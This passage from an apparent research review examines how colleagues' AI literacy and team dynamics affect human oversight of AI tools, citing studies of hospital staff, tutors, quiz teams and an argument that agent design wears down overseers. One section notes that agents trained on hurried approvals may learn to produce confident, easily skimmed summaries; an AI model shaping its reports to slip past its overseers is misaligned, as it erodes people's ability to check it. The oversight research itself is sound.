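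The theory began with couples, but according to Lewis and Herndon (2011) researchers have since applied it to many kinds of teams, including product development and global sales teams. Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, adds that a group also has to send information to the right members and coordinate how to get it back. So the nurse would have to pass the odd reading to the specialist, and the specialist would have to know which nurse to ask about it. A review of 64 studies by Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021), abstracted in the online notes *Transactive Memory Systems*, found that these systems form through communication about expertise. If a hospital appoints a specialist without telling the wards what she does, they are unlikely to call her.

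Wegner and colleagues tested the theory on 59 dating couples. They kept some couples together and paired the other people with strangers, then had each pair study 64 sentences on seven subjects, such as history, television and alcohol. They told some pairs who should remember which subject. Each person then worked alone to write down what they remembered, and the researchers counted the items that at least one partner had recalled.

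| Average number of items recalled by a pair | Couples | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 31.4 | 27.6 |
| Instructions on who remembers what | 23.8 | 30.1 |

Without instructions, the couples did better than the strangers, although Wegner and colleagues call this result "not particularly robust". With instructions, the couples did clearly worse, presumably because the new division of labour interfered with their existing one. Students memorising facts about television are very different from hospital staff, but the same trouble could arise on a ward where the nurses have always told the charge nurse about anything odd. After the hospital names a specialist, everyone might assume for a few months that someone else has told her.

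A bigger problem with relying on this theory is that colleagues have to see that a matter concerns the AI system before they can look up the right expert, and that takes some knowledge of the system. In the experiment, every sentence had an obvious subject. A sentence about melon liqueur, for example, clearly belonged under alcohol. Events on a ward are harder to classify. The nurse sees the grey man as a clinical emergency, the pharmacist sees a slow pulse as a drug effect, and the clerk sees the pregnant woman as someone who needs a bed.

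| What happens | What a colleague must know in order to call |
|---|---|
| A grey, sweating patient has a score of 12 | What a very ill patient looks like, and that the score can be wrong |
| A patient thrashes about while the nurse takes his pulse | That the score uses this reading |
| A patient takes a drug that slows the pulse | What the drug does, and that the score uses the pulse |
| A pregnant woman arrives on a general ward | That the score is not meant for pregnant patients |
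| A physician copies an alert into the notes | That readers will take it for his own judgement |
| The score is 40 when the patient's true risk deserves a 70 | Nothing would help, if the patient looks much like any other |
| The score slowly gets worse after a software change | Nothing would help, since the decline shows only across many patients |

For the first five, a colleague needs ordinary professional knowledge and one or two facts about this particular score, which would fit on a card. They don't need to understand how prediction models learn. For the last two, even AI experts would notice nothing at the bedside, and the specialist would have to find the problem in the hospital's data. The transactive memory argument is therefore mostly right about errors that somebody can see, provided that the colleague knows those few facts.

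A card covers only one system, so a nurse who works with six AI tools needs six cards, and each goes out of date when a manufacturer changes something. At some point it may be easier to teach her how such tools go wrong in general. A nurse can also know that the score is sometimes wrong and still not doubt it at four in the morning, after 300 scores that were fine. Sterz and colleagues describe how long experience without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness", a term from automation research, and it isn't clear that a fact on a card protects anybody against that.

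### Is the system's design the bigger obstacle?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now build and deploy AI agents itself harms human oversight. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human involvement, for example by planning, writing and testing a computer program. If they are right, an overseer could fail even if all her colleagues were experts on AI.

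Mitchell and colleagues argue that the person who uses an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. The agent asks for her approval so often that she stops paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. It also produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can review them. Over time, her skills may suffer too. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the more its operators' skills fade, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same with agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired overseer's hasty approvals may teach the agents to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which makes the next overseer's job harder still.

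Mitchell and colleagues cite workplace research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also analyses the rules of thumb developers use to cope with the difficulty of reviewing an agent's work. Other evidence is weaker, including self-reports and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as initial evidence.

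Only some of this may apply to the nurse specialist. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. By that distinction, an early-warning score is closer to a search engine, because it returns a single number and the specialist doesn't have to follow a long chain of machine actions. But fatigue and fading skills could still affect her. If she spends her days checking scores on a screen and seldom examines a patient, she may gradually lose the clinical judgement that made her competent.

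Poor design mainly lowers the detection rate, and the 0.9 used in the example may be too high. Suppose the specialist recognises only 40% of the errors that reach her. With reporting at 0.5 and carry-through at 0.8, the share corrected falls to 0.16. Raising reporting to 0.9 would bring it to 0.29, while restoring detection to 0.9 would bring it to 0.36. In that case, the hospital should fix the design first. A gain of ten percentage points is worth most on whichever rate is lowest, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure which rate that is. They write mostly about one person who both uses an agent and oversees it, so they say little about colleagues and don't compare the two obstacles.

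Their objection can be taken further than they take it, and the stronger version seems more serious for the ward. Much of what looks like a colleague's ignorance may result from design. The pharmacist doesn't know that the score uses the pulse because her screen doesn't show it. The technician undoes an override because the system displays it the same way as a fault. With better software, neither of them might need to know anything about AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into what makes a good job, similarly links the design of an overseer's interface to the four conditions.

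Still, Mitchell and colleagues don't think better tools are enough. They argue that no interface can by itself cure the fatigue of long sessions, so employers also have to organise the work differently. Software also depends on the information people enter. Even with a box for "patient restless" next to the pulse, a ward nurse is unlikely to tick it on a busy night unless she knows how the pulse reading affects the score.

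## How uneven is AI knowledge at work, and does more of it help people catch AI errors?

People who work with the same AI system can know very different amounts about AI. In a knowledge test of radiotherapy staff, published in 2026, the typical medical physicist got 16 of 22 questions right and the typical radiation therapist got nine. It is much less clear that closing such a gap would help people catch AI errors. The best evidence in favour comes from a Romanian hospital, where nurses who knew more about the rules for an AI early-warning system were far more likely to follow them. But the researchers judged this from what the nurses wrote in the records and did not measure how many errors they caught.

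Nearly all of this research is on people who use or judge AI outputs themselves, so it provides only indirect evidence about an overseer who depends on her colleagues.

### The gap inside one department

Radiation oncology is a good place to look for the gap because its staff already work with AI and divide that work between professions. Before treatment, someone must outline the tumour and the surrounding healthy organs on a scan. In departments that use AI for this, the software draws the outlines and staff check them instead of drawing them slice by slice. Medical physicists commission these systems, radiation therapists operate them and treat the patients, and radiation oncologists, who are physicians, review the outputs and bear ultimate responsibility.

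Malone, Callens and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the AI readiness gap*, tested staff online between September and November 2025. A panel of nine specialists had cut a pool of 55 multiple-choice questions to 22 and tried to make them answerable without a programming background. Of the 760 people who started the test, 528 finished it, including 53 in other jobs, such as engineers and nurses.

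| Profession | People who finished | Median score | Questions right, out of 22 | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical physicists | 306 | 72.7% | 16 | 59.1–86.4% |
| Radiation oncologists | 89 | 54.5% | 12 | 40.9–68.2% |
| Radiation therapists | 80 | 40.9% | 9 | 13.6–55.7% |

About a quarter of the therapists got three questions or fewer right. If each question had four options, someone guessing blindly would get five or six right, so some of them may have given up and clicked through the questions.

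The professions probably differ more in what they have been taught than in ability. Medical physics includes AI in its core curriculum, but Malone and colleagues know of no major professional body that requires AI education for oncologists or therapists. Staff with 20 or more years of experience scored no better than those who had qualified within the last five. People with some AI training scored higher than people with none, and those who had attended a workshop did about as well as those with a certificate or degree. But people who sign up for an AI workshop are probably already more interested in the subject.

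Some of the gaps hardly matter to an overseer. Oncologists and therapists did badly on terms such as "loss function", the formula that measures how wrong a model is while it learns, but a therapist can check an outline without knowing that. They did best on questions about clinical data, such as how a change in medical practice can make a model less accurate, which is much closer to what they need to know to notice errors.

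More worryingly, when asked how certain a model's prediction was, most oncologists and therapists chose answers that treated it as definite rather than as a probability. A ward nurse with the same misconception would see no reason to question a low early-warning score.

All three professions probably know less than the table suggests, because a voluntary online test attracts people who are interested in AI. More oncologists (41%) and therapists (37%) dropped out than physicists (25%), but a check that included the dropouts put the professions in the same order. So a physicist who oversees an outlining tool is in much the same position as the nurse specialist on the invented ward. The physicist is likely to know a fair amount about AI, while the therapists at the treatment machine, who see every patient, are likely to know the least.

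### What nurses say about themselves

Most surveys of AI literacy don't test anybody. They ask people how far they agree with statements about their own abilities. Xie, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence literacy and associations with thriving at work among nurses*, did this with 1,000 nurses from 62 hospitals in the Chinese province of Anhui. The nurses rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 12 statements about recognising AI, using it, evaluating it and handling its ethical risks. The researchers then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and settled on three groups:

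- 33.2% rated themselves lowest overall, with particularly low scores on ethics;
- 53.8% were in the middle, and felt more at home with recognising AI than with using or evaluating it;
- 13.0% rated themselves highly on everything.

About one in eight of the 1,000 nurses felt confident about every aspect of AI, while half used AI tools at least once a week. Only 24.9% had received any AI training. Training seems to help confidence a little, since 19% of the trained nurses felt confident about every aspect, compared with 11% of the untrained. Nearly two thirds of the nurses with this confidence had never had any AI training.

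More experienced nurses were less confident. Only 7% of those with more than five years' experience were in the top group, compared with 19% of those with five years or less. In radiation oncology, experience made no difference to tested knowledge. Newer nurses in Anhui may know more about AI or just feel more comfortable with it, and we can't tell which from this kind of questionnaire.

Other health care workers are in a similar position to the nurses in Anhui. Ang, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *The Scale for AI Literacy in Health Care Workers*, surveyed 425 employees of a large health care provider in Singapore, a third of them administrative staff. Seventy per cent had no formal AI training, and 54% rated their own AI literacy low or very low, yet 38% used AI at work every day. The administrative staff matter here because they include the kind of colleague who enters an overseer's data,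 and studies of clinicians usually leave such colleagues out.

### Can a questionnaire measure AI literacy?

Self-ratings reflect confidence as well as knowledge. The radiation oncology study collected both self-ratings and test scores. On average, people who rated their AI knowledge higher also did better on the test, and Malone and colleagues conclude that self-ratings can be used to monitor a workforce. That seems fair for comparing large groups, but self-ratings are less reliable for individuals, since some people who rated their knowledge as "none" or "basic" scored near the top.

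Overrating one's AI knowledge matters more for oversight than underrating it. A nurse who overrates herself may not call the specialist when she needs to, whereas underrating herself may only lead to an unnecessary call. The radiation oncology test provides little evidence about people who overrate themselves, because only 16 of the physicists, oncologists and therapists who finished it described their knowledge as advanced.

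AI literacy scales have known weaknesses. Ang and colleagues reviewed the existing ones and found that many suited only a narrow group such as medical students, left out important skills or had uneven statistical quality. They then built a scale of 14 statements on which health workers rate themselves. As a check, they confirmed that people with higher scores had more AI training, used AI more often and rated their own AI literacy higher. But the last of those checks compares one self-rating with another, and nobody in the study took a knowledge test. Ang and colleagues also write that self-assessed competence ultimately determines whether staff use AI safely, although they didn't measure safe use.

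Xie and colleagues surveyed nurses in Anhui using a scale designed for the general public. They acknowledge that the scores show how nurses see their own general AI literacy, and are not an objective assessment of their competence with AI in nursing.

Papers on such scales tend to stress Cronbach's alpha, a measure of whether people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Its maximum is 1, and the alphas here are high, at 0.94 for both self-rating scales and 0.90 for the radiation oncology test. But a high alpha doesn't show that self-ratings are accurate, because someone who overrates himself on one statement will probably overrate himself on the next, which also raises alpha.

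The radiation oncology figures are therefore more reliable evidence of how uneven AI knowledge is than the surveys of nurses. But even a good test measures only what people know when they answer questions, not what they do on a busy shift.

### Do nurses who know more use an early-warning system better?

Whether people who understand AI check it better is less settled than some reviews suggest. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (Alsolamy, Aldirawi and Che Hassan, 2026) concludes that structured training makes nurses' decisions faster and more accurate, but it has too little evidence to support a conclusion about accuracy. Only three of the 34 publications it reviewed are original empirical studies, and most of the others are themselves reviews or overviews. One of the three also seems to have used AI to teach teamwork in virtual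 reality, rather than to teach nurses about AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026) provide more solid evidence from a setting very similar to the invented ward. A 1,050-bed university hospital in western Romania uses an AI system that scores adult inpatients for signs of deterioration and sends alerts to the nurses' station. The researchers studied whether, among 87 nurses on 16 wards, those with more "AI legal literacy" were better at following the hospital's procedure for the system.

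The literacy test had 24 multiple-choice questions on the EU AI Act, data protection, informing patients, reporting incidents, and liability and oversight. Ten of them described a short scene on a ward and asked what the rules required of the nurse. The average score was 47 out of 100.

To measure behaviour, two auditors who didn't know the test results examined ten randomly chosen interactions with the system for each nurse. A nurse counted as following the procedure only if she met five requirements every time they applied:

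- she recorded that she had verified the output before acting on it;
- she recorded which AI tool and version she had used;
- she noted that the patient knew AI had contributed to a decision, where the procedure required this;
- she reported any output that didn't fit the patient through the hospital's incident system;
- she passed no identifiable patient data to AI tools that the hospital had not approved.

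Just over half of the nurses, 44 of 87, managed all five. Each extra 10 points on the literacy test multiplied the odds of doing so by 5.16, after adjustment for training, qualifications, age and a few other differences. If a nurse had a 50% chance of following the procedure, a similar nurse who scored 10 points higher would have had an 84% chance. The estimate is rough because there were so few nurses, and the 95% confidence interval corresponds to a chance between 67% and 93%.

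This effect is very large, but literacy itself probably accounts for only part of it. The test and the audit drew on the same rules. For example, the test included a question on whether nurses must tell patients about alerts that lead to a medical review, and the auditors checked whether nurses had recorded doing so. Tănase and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may have inflated the result. Conscientious nurses may also be more likely both to learn the rules and to keep good records, without one causing the other. Because the nurses took the test after the months that the auditors examined, some may have learned the rules by following them.

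The results for training are weaker. Of the nurses who had attended a course on AI rules and data protection, 70% followed the procedure, compared with 36% of the others. But the trained nurses also had higher qualifications and a better opinion of AI. When the researchers weighted the data to make the two groups more alike, the difference shrank so much that chance could explain it. Perhaps how much a nurse remembers from a course matters, rather than whether she attended one, though the study can't establish that either.

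A bigger problem for studying errors is that the auditors could check only what the nurses had documented. A nurse can write "verified" after a quick glance at the score, or examine the patient thoroughly and forget to write anything. Legal literacy also isn't the same as understanding how the system fails, since a nurse could probably get nearly full marks without knowing which readings the score uses.

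Still, one of the five requirements, reporting output that doesn't fit the patient, comes close to what an overseer needs from her colleagues. Nurses should have made such a report in 148 of the 870 interactions. These cases involved 61 nurses, of whom 38 reported every one and 23 left at least one unreported. This is rare real-world evidence on the reporting rate, though it counts nurses rather than errors.

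The true figures are probably worse. The auditors could recognise a misfit only when the system raised an alert although all the recorded vital signs were normal, or when the nurse herself had noted that the output didn't match what she saw. They would have missed a reassuring score based on an invented breathing rate. The 87 nurses were also a select group, mostly shift coordinators and senior staff whom the hospital had assigned to respond to alerts. Other nurses on the same wards see the alerts but don't document a response, and nobody audited them. The study also can't show whether literacy made nurses more likely to report misfits in particular, because the odds ratio covers all five requirements together. It stayed almost as high, at 4.38, when the researchers left out the two requirements that apply only in certain situations, including reporting.

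The audit also found behaviour that an overseer would find hard to see. Six of the 87 nurses had passed identifiable patient data to AI tools that the hospital hadn't approved. In two of those cases, output from such a tool had ended up in the nursing notes, where a specialist would expect a nurse's own observations.

### Does expertise protect people from wrong advice?

A colleague who knows nothing about AI may still know her own field well enough to doubt a wrong output. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in education by comparing 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 crowd workers, people who take part in online studies for pay. Everyone read a short lesson on how to praise pupils well, for instance by praising effort and not just saying "good job", and then judged whether examples of praise were effective.

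For most of the examples, participants also saw a label from GPT-4, a language model, rating the praise as effective or ineffective. The researchers arranged for 16 of every 20 labels to be correct. Some versions of the screen also showed the model's written reasons or highlighted the words it marked as important, and each participant used every version in turn.

| What participants saw | Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | Crowd workers wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when the AI was right | Crowd workers wrong when the AI was right |
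|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI label | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Label and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Label and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Label, highlighted words and reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

When the AI gave only labels, the tutors accepted 66.0% of the wrong ones and the crowd workers accepted 75.5%. These figures overstate how much the AI misled people, because the examples it got wrong were hard, and both groups misjudged about half of them even without a label. A wrong label lowered the tutors' accuracy on these examples by 14 percentage points and the crowd workers' by 22, so the tutors' background gave them some protection, but far from enough. When the AI also gave written reasons, the tutors accepted three quarters of its errors and no longer did clearly better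 than the crowd workers.

The tutors were also more likely to reject correct labels. They were more sceptical of the AI, but no better at telling its good labels from its bad ones. Suppose each group judges 100 examples with labels only, 20 of them with a wrong label. The tutors would reject about 7 of the wrong labels and 16 of the correct ones, while the crowd workers would reject about 5 and 11. In both groups, only about three in ten rejections would be justified.

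Signal detection theory, a standard way to separate caution from discernment, gives the same answer. Its measure of discernment is

d′ = z(share of wrong labels rejected) − z(share of correct labels rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means no discernment at all. Based on the group averages, d′ is about 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the crowd workers.

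Scepticism can still be useful. In those 100 examples, the tutors would catch about two more errors than the crowd workers and wrongly reject about six more correct labels. That does more good than harm if a missed error is more than three times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, as it often would be on a hospital ward. Chen and colleagues' experiment counted all mistakes equally. With labels only, the tutors got 70% of the examples right and the crowd workers 74%, while the AI alone would have got 80%.

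This result may not carry over well to hospitals. The tutors were no better than the crowd workers at judging praise without AI, so "experts" may be too strong a word for them. A physician with twenty years of practice has a much bigger advantage over a layperson than the tutors had over the crowd workers. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. Participants spent six or seven seconds on each labeled example, and the researchers made sure that the first five labels were correct, which may have encouraged trust. The researchers didn't measure AI literacy, so some of the difference between the groups may come from what they knew or believed about AI.

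### Equal AI literacy, unequal results

In a study of 523 early-career US employees at the accounting and advisory firm KPMG, AI literacy didn't separate those who worked well with AI from those who didn't. KPMG ran the study with the University of Texas at Austin, whose McCombs School of Business describes the main result in *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* as dramatic differences between employees with nearly identical knowledge and skill.

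In the study described in KPMG's *Shaping early career success in the age of AI*, employees worked with an AI agent on tasks that resembled their usual client work. The researchers first measured what the agent could do alone, then compared the employees' results with that baseline. Some people improved on the agent's work, others matched it, and others made it worse. KPMG reports that critical thinking, AI literacy and domain knowledge "were not clear signals of performance". HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that the people who fell short had scored just as high on all three as those who did best. They often pursued irrelevant issues or steered the agent in the wrong direction.

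This result doesn't show that AI literacy is useless. If the employees knew nearly the same amount, differences in knowledge could hardly have explained differences in their results. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of who wins among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. The study therefore offers some evidence about the gap between a fairly knowledgeable employee and a slightly more knowledgeable one, but very little about the gap between a medical physicist and a therapist who got three questions right.

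The task also differed from oversight, because the employees were trying to improve an agent's work. Someone can do that well, for example by giving better instructions, without being good at spotting errors. KPMG studied its own staff, so it would help if somebody without a stake in the firm repeated the study.

Liu and Ko (2026) make a similar argument about hospitals in *Beyond AI Literacy*, though without data. They argue that health workers who understand AI equally well can contribute very differently, because some use it mainly for their own work while others coordinate colleagues and fit AI into shared routines. A nurse manager who does this coordinating could be more useful to an overseer than a physician who knows more about AI. However, Liu and Ko discuss how hospitals adopt AI, not how they catch its mistakes.

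### What this means for a colleague who isn't the overseer

The nurses, tutors and consultants in these studies had to decide what to do with an AI output. An overseer's colleague often has the smaller job of entering accurate data and reporting anything odd. The Romanian study is the most encouraging for that job, because it found that nurses who knew a procedure tended to follow it. This finding fits with giving colleagues a card with a few facts about one system. The study gives much less support to a general course on AI, since its test barely covered how AI works.

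A general course might still help. A hospital could test this by training the nurses on a randomly chosen half of its wards, then feeding wrong scores into a simulation and counting how many the nurses on each ward report. None of these studies included such a test, so they can't show whether AI training makes colleagues report more errors.

Training that only makes colleagues more suspicious could lead them to raise many false alarms. Suppose ward nurses doubted outputs at the same rates as the tutors, 34% of wrong ones and 21% of correct ones, and called the specialist each time. If the system were wrong about 20 patients in 100, roughly three in ten calls would be justified. If it were wrong about only 2 in 100, about one call in 30 would be. The share of false alarms therefore rises as the system becomes more accurate. Colleagues would help the specialist more if they learned which outputs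 to doubt, such as a restless patient's score.

Timing may matter as much as knowledge. Tutors who hadn't seen the AI's label disagreed with 48% of its wrong labels, while those who had seen it disagreed with only 34%. That 14-point gap is larger than the 10-point gap between tutors and crowd workers who both saw the label. So a ward nurse who knows nothing about AI but assesses the patient herself before looking at the score could be a better source for the specialist than a more knowledgeable nurse who looks at the score first.

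## What happens in groups whose members differ in what they know about the AI?

A nurse who forms her own view of a patient before looking at the score still has to hold on to it afterwards, and so does everyone she talks to. Experiments on groups suggest that this is hard. In one quiz tournament, teams answered before seeing the AIs' suggestions. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team usually kept it, even though another AI suggested the right one. The teams did far better with AI than without it, but those that were best at the quiz weren't the best at using AI.

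Experiments like this come closer to the nurse specialist's position than studies of people working alone, but they are still indirect evidence. None of the experiments described here varies how much colleagues know about AI while keeping the overseer's competence the same.

### A manager who depends on two assistants

An overseer rarely sees everything her colleagues see. Narayanan and Feigh studied this problem in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, using a computer task set in a storm-struck city. Each participant was a manager who had to place food and a generator where people needed them most, with one AI agent helping with each. Both agents had detailed data on flooding and areas closed to deliveries, which each condensed into a single map for the manager. The agents were right only half the time, and the manager could accept or override their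 suggestions.

Narayanan and Feigh compared four groups of participants, varying whether the agents processed the shared data in the same way or contradicted each other, and whether the managers learned beforehand that the agents could be inconsistent and how this would affect the maps. They call this knowledge a team model, meaning a person's understanding of how her teammates work and where they go wrong. They distinguish it from a task model, which is her understanding of the work itself.

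Managers with a team model made better decisions over time, and they were no slower and reported no heavier workload. They accepted more of the agents' suggestions without becoming biased towards them. When the agents contradicted each other, these managers were also better at judging which agent was more competent. Managers without a team model were more vigilant, but this took more effort. Staying vigilant is also fairly easy when half the suggestions are wrong, whereas a specialist whose score is right 98 times in 100 would struggle to do so.

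To answer the question about the ward, we would want an experiment that keeps the knowledge of the person in charge fixed and varies her colleagues. This experiment does almost the opposite, since it varies what she knows and gives her assistants whose faults are fixed. The assistants were also software, so the experiment leaves out colleagues who forget to report something or are afraid to.

It does suggest a way around the problem. If the specialist can't make every nurse understand the score, she might learn what mistakes each ward tends to make. For example, she may know that the surgical ward often copies forward the last breathing rate, or that the night staff on another ward never call. This knowledge would be a team model of her human colleagues. She would have to build it herself, because no one provides a description of the nurses' typical errors.

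Narayanan and Feigh also point out that an expert in the field may have an excellent task model and still expect the wrong things from an unfamiliar AI system. Under time pressure, a manager who sees only condensed information may be unable to trace a failure to its source. Gaube and colleagues describe a real case of condensed information in the automatic insulin pumps worn by some people with type 1 diabetes. The patient, or a parent with no medical education, watches the pump from hour to hour and notices shakiness or sweating. The clinician later reads logs that may leave out exercise or illness. The clinician has more expertise, but only the parent may know that the child had been running around all afternoon.

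### Facts that only one person holds

Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study groups whose members know different things. Each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that no one else has. The shared facts suggest a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the facts they don't share. Groups often fail because they spend their time discussing what they all already knew.

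A hidden profile could easily arise on the ward. Everyone can see that a patient's score is a reassuring 20. The pharmacist knows that the patient takes a drug that slows the pulse, the ward nurse knows that he has become confused since lunch, and the specialist knows that the score relies on the pulse. Each fact is unremarkable by itself, but together they mean that someone should examine him now. The score is the only information all three share, so they may mostly talk about it.

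*Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl, 2024) gives some reason to take that risk seriously. The researchers gave 20 teams of three or four people a difficult puzzle and a voice-only AI assistant. They randomly assigned each team an assistant that sounded human or robotic and gave helpful or misleading information. They treated each of the assistant's remarks as a small experiment and found that the assistant influenced the language the team used. This doesn't show that teams overlooked facts. But if an AI system can shape the conversation, a pharmacist who isn't sure that her drug chart is relevant may find it harder to bring up.

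The puzzle teams also differ from a ward in how they divide the work. Narayanan and Feigh distinguish groups, whose members have similar expertise and duties, from teams, whose members have different roles and rely on each other. They argue that research on people working with AI has mostly studied groups. By their definitions, the quiz teams in the next experiment are also groups, since everyone hears the same question and anyone may answer, while a hospital's multidisciplinary team would be a team.

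### Teams that answered before they saw the AI

The most detailed results come from *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 matches. Each of the two quiz tournaments had eight AI agents, and before each round a team picked two of them. The agents had nicknames such as "Magicarp", and at first the players knew nothing about them. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

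In the most relevant part of the game, the players first agreed on an answer without the AIs. They then saw an answer from each of their two AIs, with a confidence score and a short explanation, and decided on a final answer. The researchers recorded the players' first and final answers for 1,440 decisions, so they could see what the AI had changed.

| Whose answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The players' first answer | 42.8% |
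| One of their two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever of the two AIs was right, picked with perfect hindsight | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can be effective: people take over when the system fails, they detect its errors, or people and AI together do better than either alone. The quiz teams achieved the most demanding of these, and sometimes reached a right answer that no player or AI had given at first.

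Gor and colleagues report little over-reliance. Players who started with the right answer gave it up for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. But this definition is narrower than accepting any AI output that is wrong, because it leaves out everyone who had no good answer to give up. In 50.7% of cases the players had no answer or weren't confident in it, and in those cases they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of them. These figures imply that in about 13 of every 100 decisions, a team without a firm view of its own accepted a wrong AI answer:

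0.507 × 0.963 × (1 − 0.734) ≈ 0.13

The teams got about 18 in 100 questions wrong, so roughly seven in ten of their mistakes arose this way. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable, since both AIs were wrong on 22.4% of the questions. Accepting the AI's answer was also sensible for a player who had nothing better to go on. But an overseer's colleague is often in this position. The clerk who processes benefit claims has no view of his own on most of them, so he would pass on the system's errors without ever rejecting a correct judgement of his own.

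### When an AI agrees with a wrong answer

The most worrying result came when the two AIs disagreed. When the players' first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same wrong answer while the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases. According to Gor and colleagues, strong teams were especially prone to this because their expertise made them overconfident in their first judgement.

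They contrast the 64.5% with an overall rate of 3.9%. But they also report that when both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it only 82% of the time, which would mean missing 18% of even the easiest opportunities, far more than 3.9%. The percentages are evidently shares of different totals, so it is safer to read the 64.5% on its own.

The 64.5% figure also doesn't prove that the teams were unreasonable, because it covers only cases in which the agreement turned out to be mistaken, and the players couldn't know that in advance. When a question has many possible answers, two sources seldom give the same wrong one. Suppose the players are right 43% of the time and each AI 59%, that their errors are independent, and that two wrong answers coincide one time in ten (an invented rate). If the players and one AI agree while the other AI gives a different answer, the shared answer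 is right about 82% of the time. A team that always stuck to such an answer would usually be right, but it would be wrong in every case that the 64.5% figure covers.

Agreement with an AI is weaker evidence when there are only two possible answers. If two equally accurate AIs give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, they cancel each other out and the players have to rely on their own judgement. Whether a patient looks ill is much closer to a yes-or-no question than to a quiz question. A nurse who thinks a patient looks fine and then sees a low score therefore has less reason to feel confirmed than a quiz player who thinks of an obscure answer and then sees it on the screen.

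Having colleagues commit to a judgement before they see the AI's output helps, mainly because it shows what they thought without the AI. But it doesn't stop them from sticking to a mistaken judgement once the AI has agreed with it.

### Skill at the task and skill with the AI

Gor and colleagues found that a team's skill at answering questions didn't predict its skill at using AI. Teams of middling skill struck the best balance between trusting the AI too much and too little. Some strong teams ignored the AI's correct suggestions, and some weak ones gave up their own correct answers. With only nine teams, these results could be an accident of who took part. Skill may also affect the kind of mistakes a team makes, even if it doesn't affect the number.

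If the pattern holds in hospitals, an experienced physician might be the colleague most likely to dismiss a correct warning, and a new care assistant might be the most likely to accept a wrong one. The specialist would then need to treat their objections differently, regardless of rank.

The players got better with practice. When their two AIs disagreed and one was right, they picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. They learned by watching particular AIs succeed and fail over a few hours, without any course on AI. The teams also came to choose the better agents, and their choices matched the agents' performance more closely in the in-person tournament (a correlation of 0.76) than in the online one (0.57). Gor and colleagues note that players who met in person talked more about what the AIs were like. Transactive memory would spread knowledge through a group in this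 way, but each tournament had only eight agents to rank, so chance could easily explain the difference between the two correlations.

Sometimes one attentive player was enough to correct the team. In one round, the agent Magicarp confirmed the players' answer with 95% confidence, while another agent disagreed with 80% confidence. A player pointed out that the second agent's explanation cited the actual text of the question, and the team switched to the correct answer. In general, explanations that cited specific clues made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. The confidence scores were almost useless for settling disagreements, and players who relied on them were right 52% of the time.

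The players could also mute an AI, which was the closest the tournament came to suspending a system. In a separate part of the game, the AIs could answer without asking anybody, and the team lost points for a wrong answer. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The right answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI at once. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and the teams achieved 79% of what perfect foresight would have allowed. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have.

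Quiz players learn within seconds whether an answer was right. A ward nurse who dismisses a score may not find out for days whether she was right, and may never find out if the patient moves to another ward. She would therefore learn much less from using the score than the players learned from a few hours of quizzing. We also can't learn from the tournament what happens when one member of a team understands AI and the others don't, because Gor and colleagues neither measured nor varied the players' AI literacy. They observed the teams without assigning them to different conditions, so they can't be certain what caused the mistakes.

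### Do people advised by the same AI make the same mistakes?

If every colleague consults the same system, they might all make the same mistake, and their agreement would reassure the specialist. In the disaster-relief experiment, when the two agents processed the data in the same way, their maps were identical, and on six of the 12 tasks both were wrong. When they processed the data differently, they were wrong on different tasks, so the manager had two conflicting maps. These contradictions made the agents worse at working together, but the manager could see them. Two nurses who have read the same faulty score are more like the agents with identical maps.

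Sources can share mistakes even when they haven't influenced each other, because some cases are hard. In the quiz, a randomly picked AI was wrong 40.6% of the time. If the errors of a team's two AIs had been independent, both would have been wrong on 0.406² = 16.5% of questions, but both were wrong on 22.4%. Some of the AIs relied on the same underlying models, which may have contributed to the overlap.

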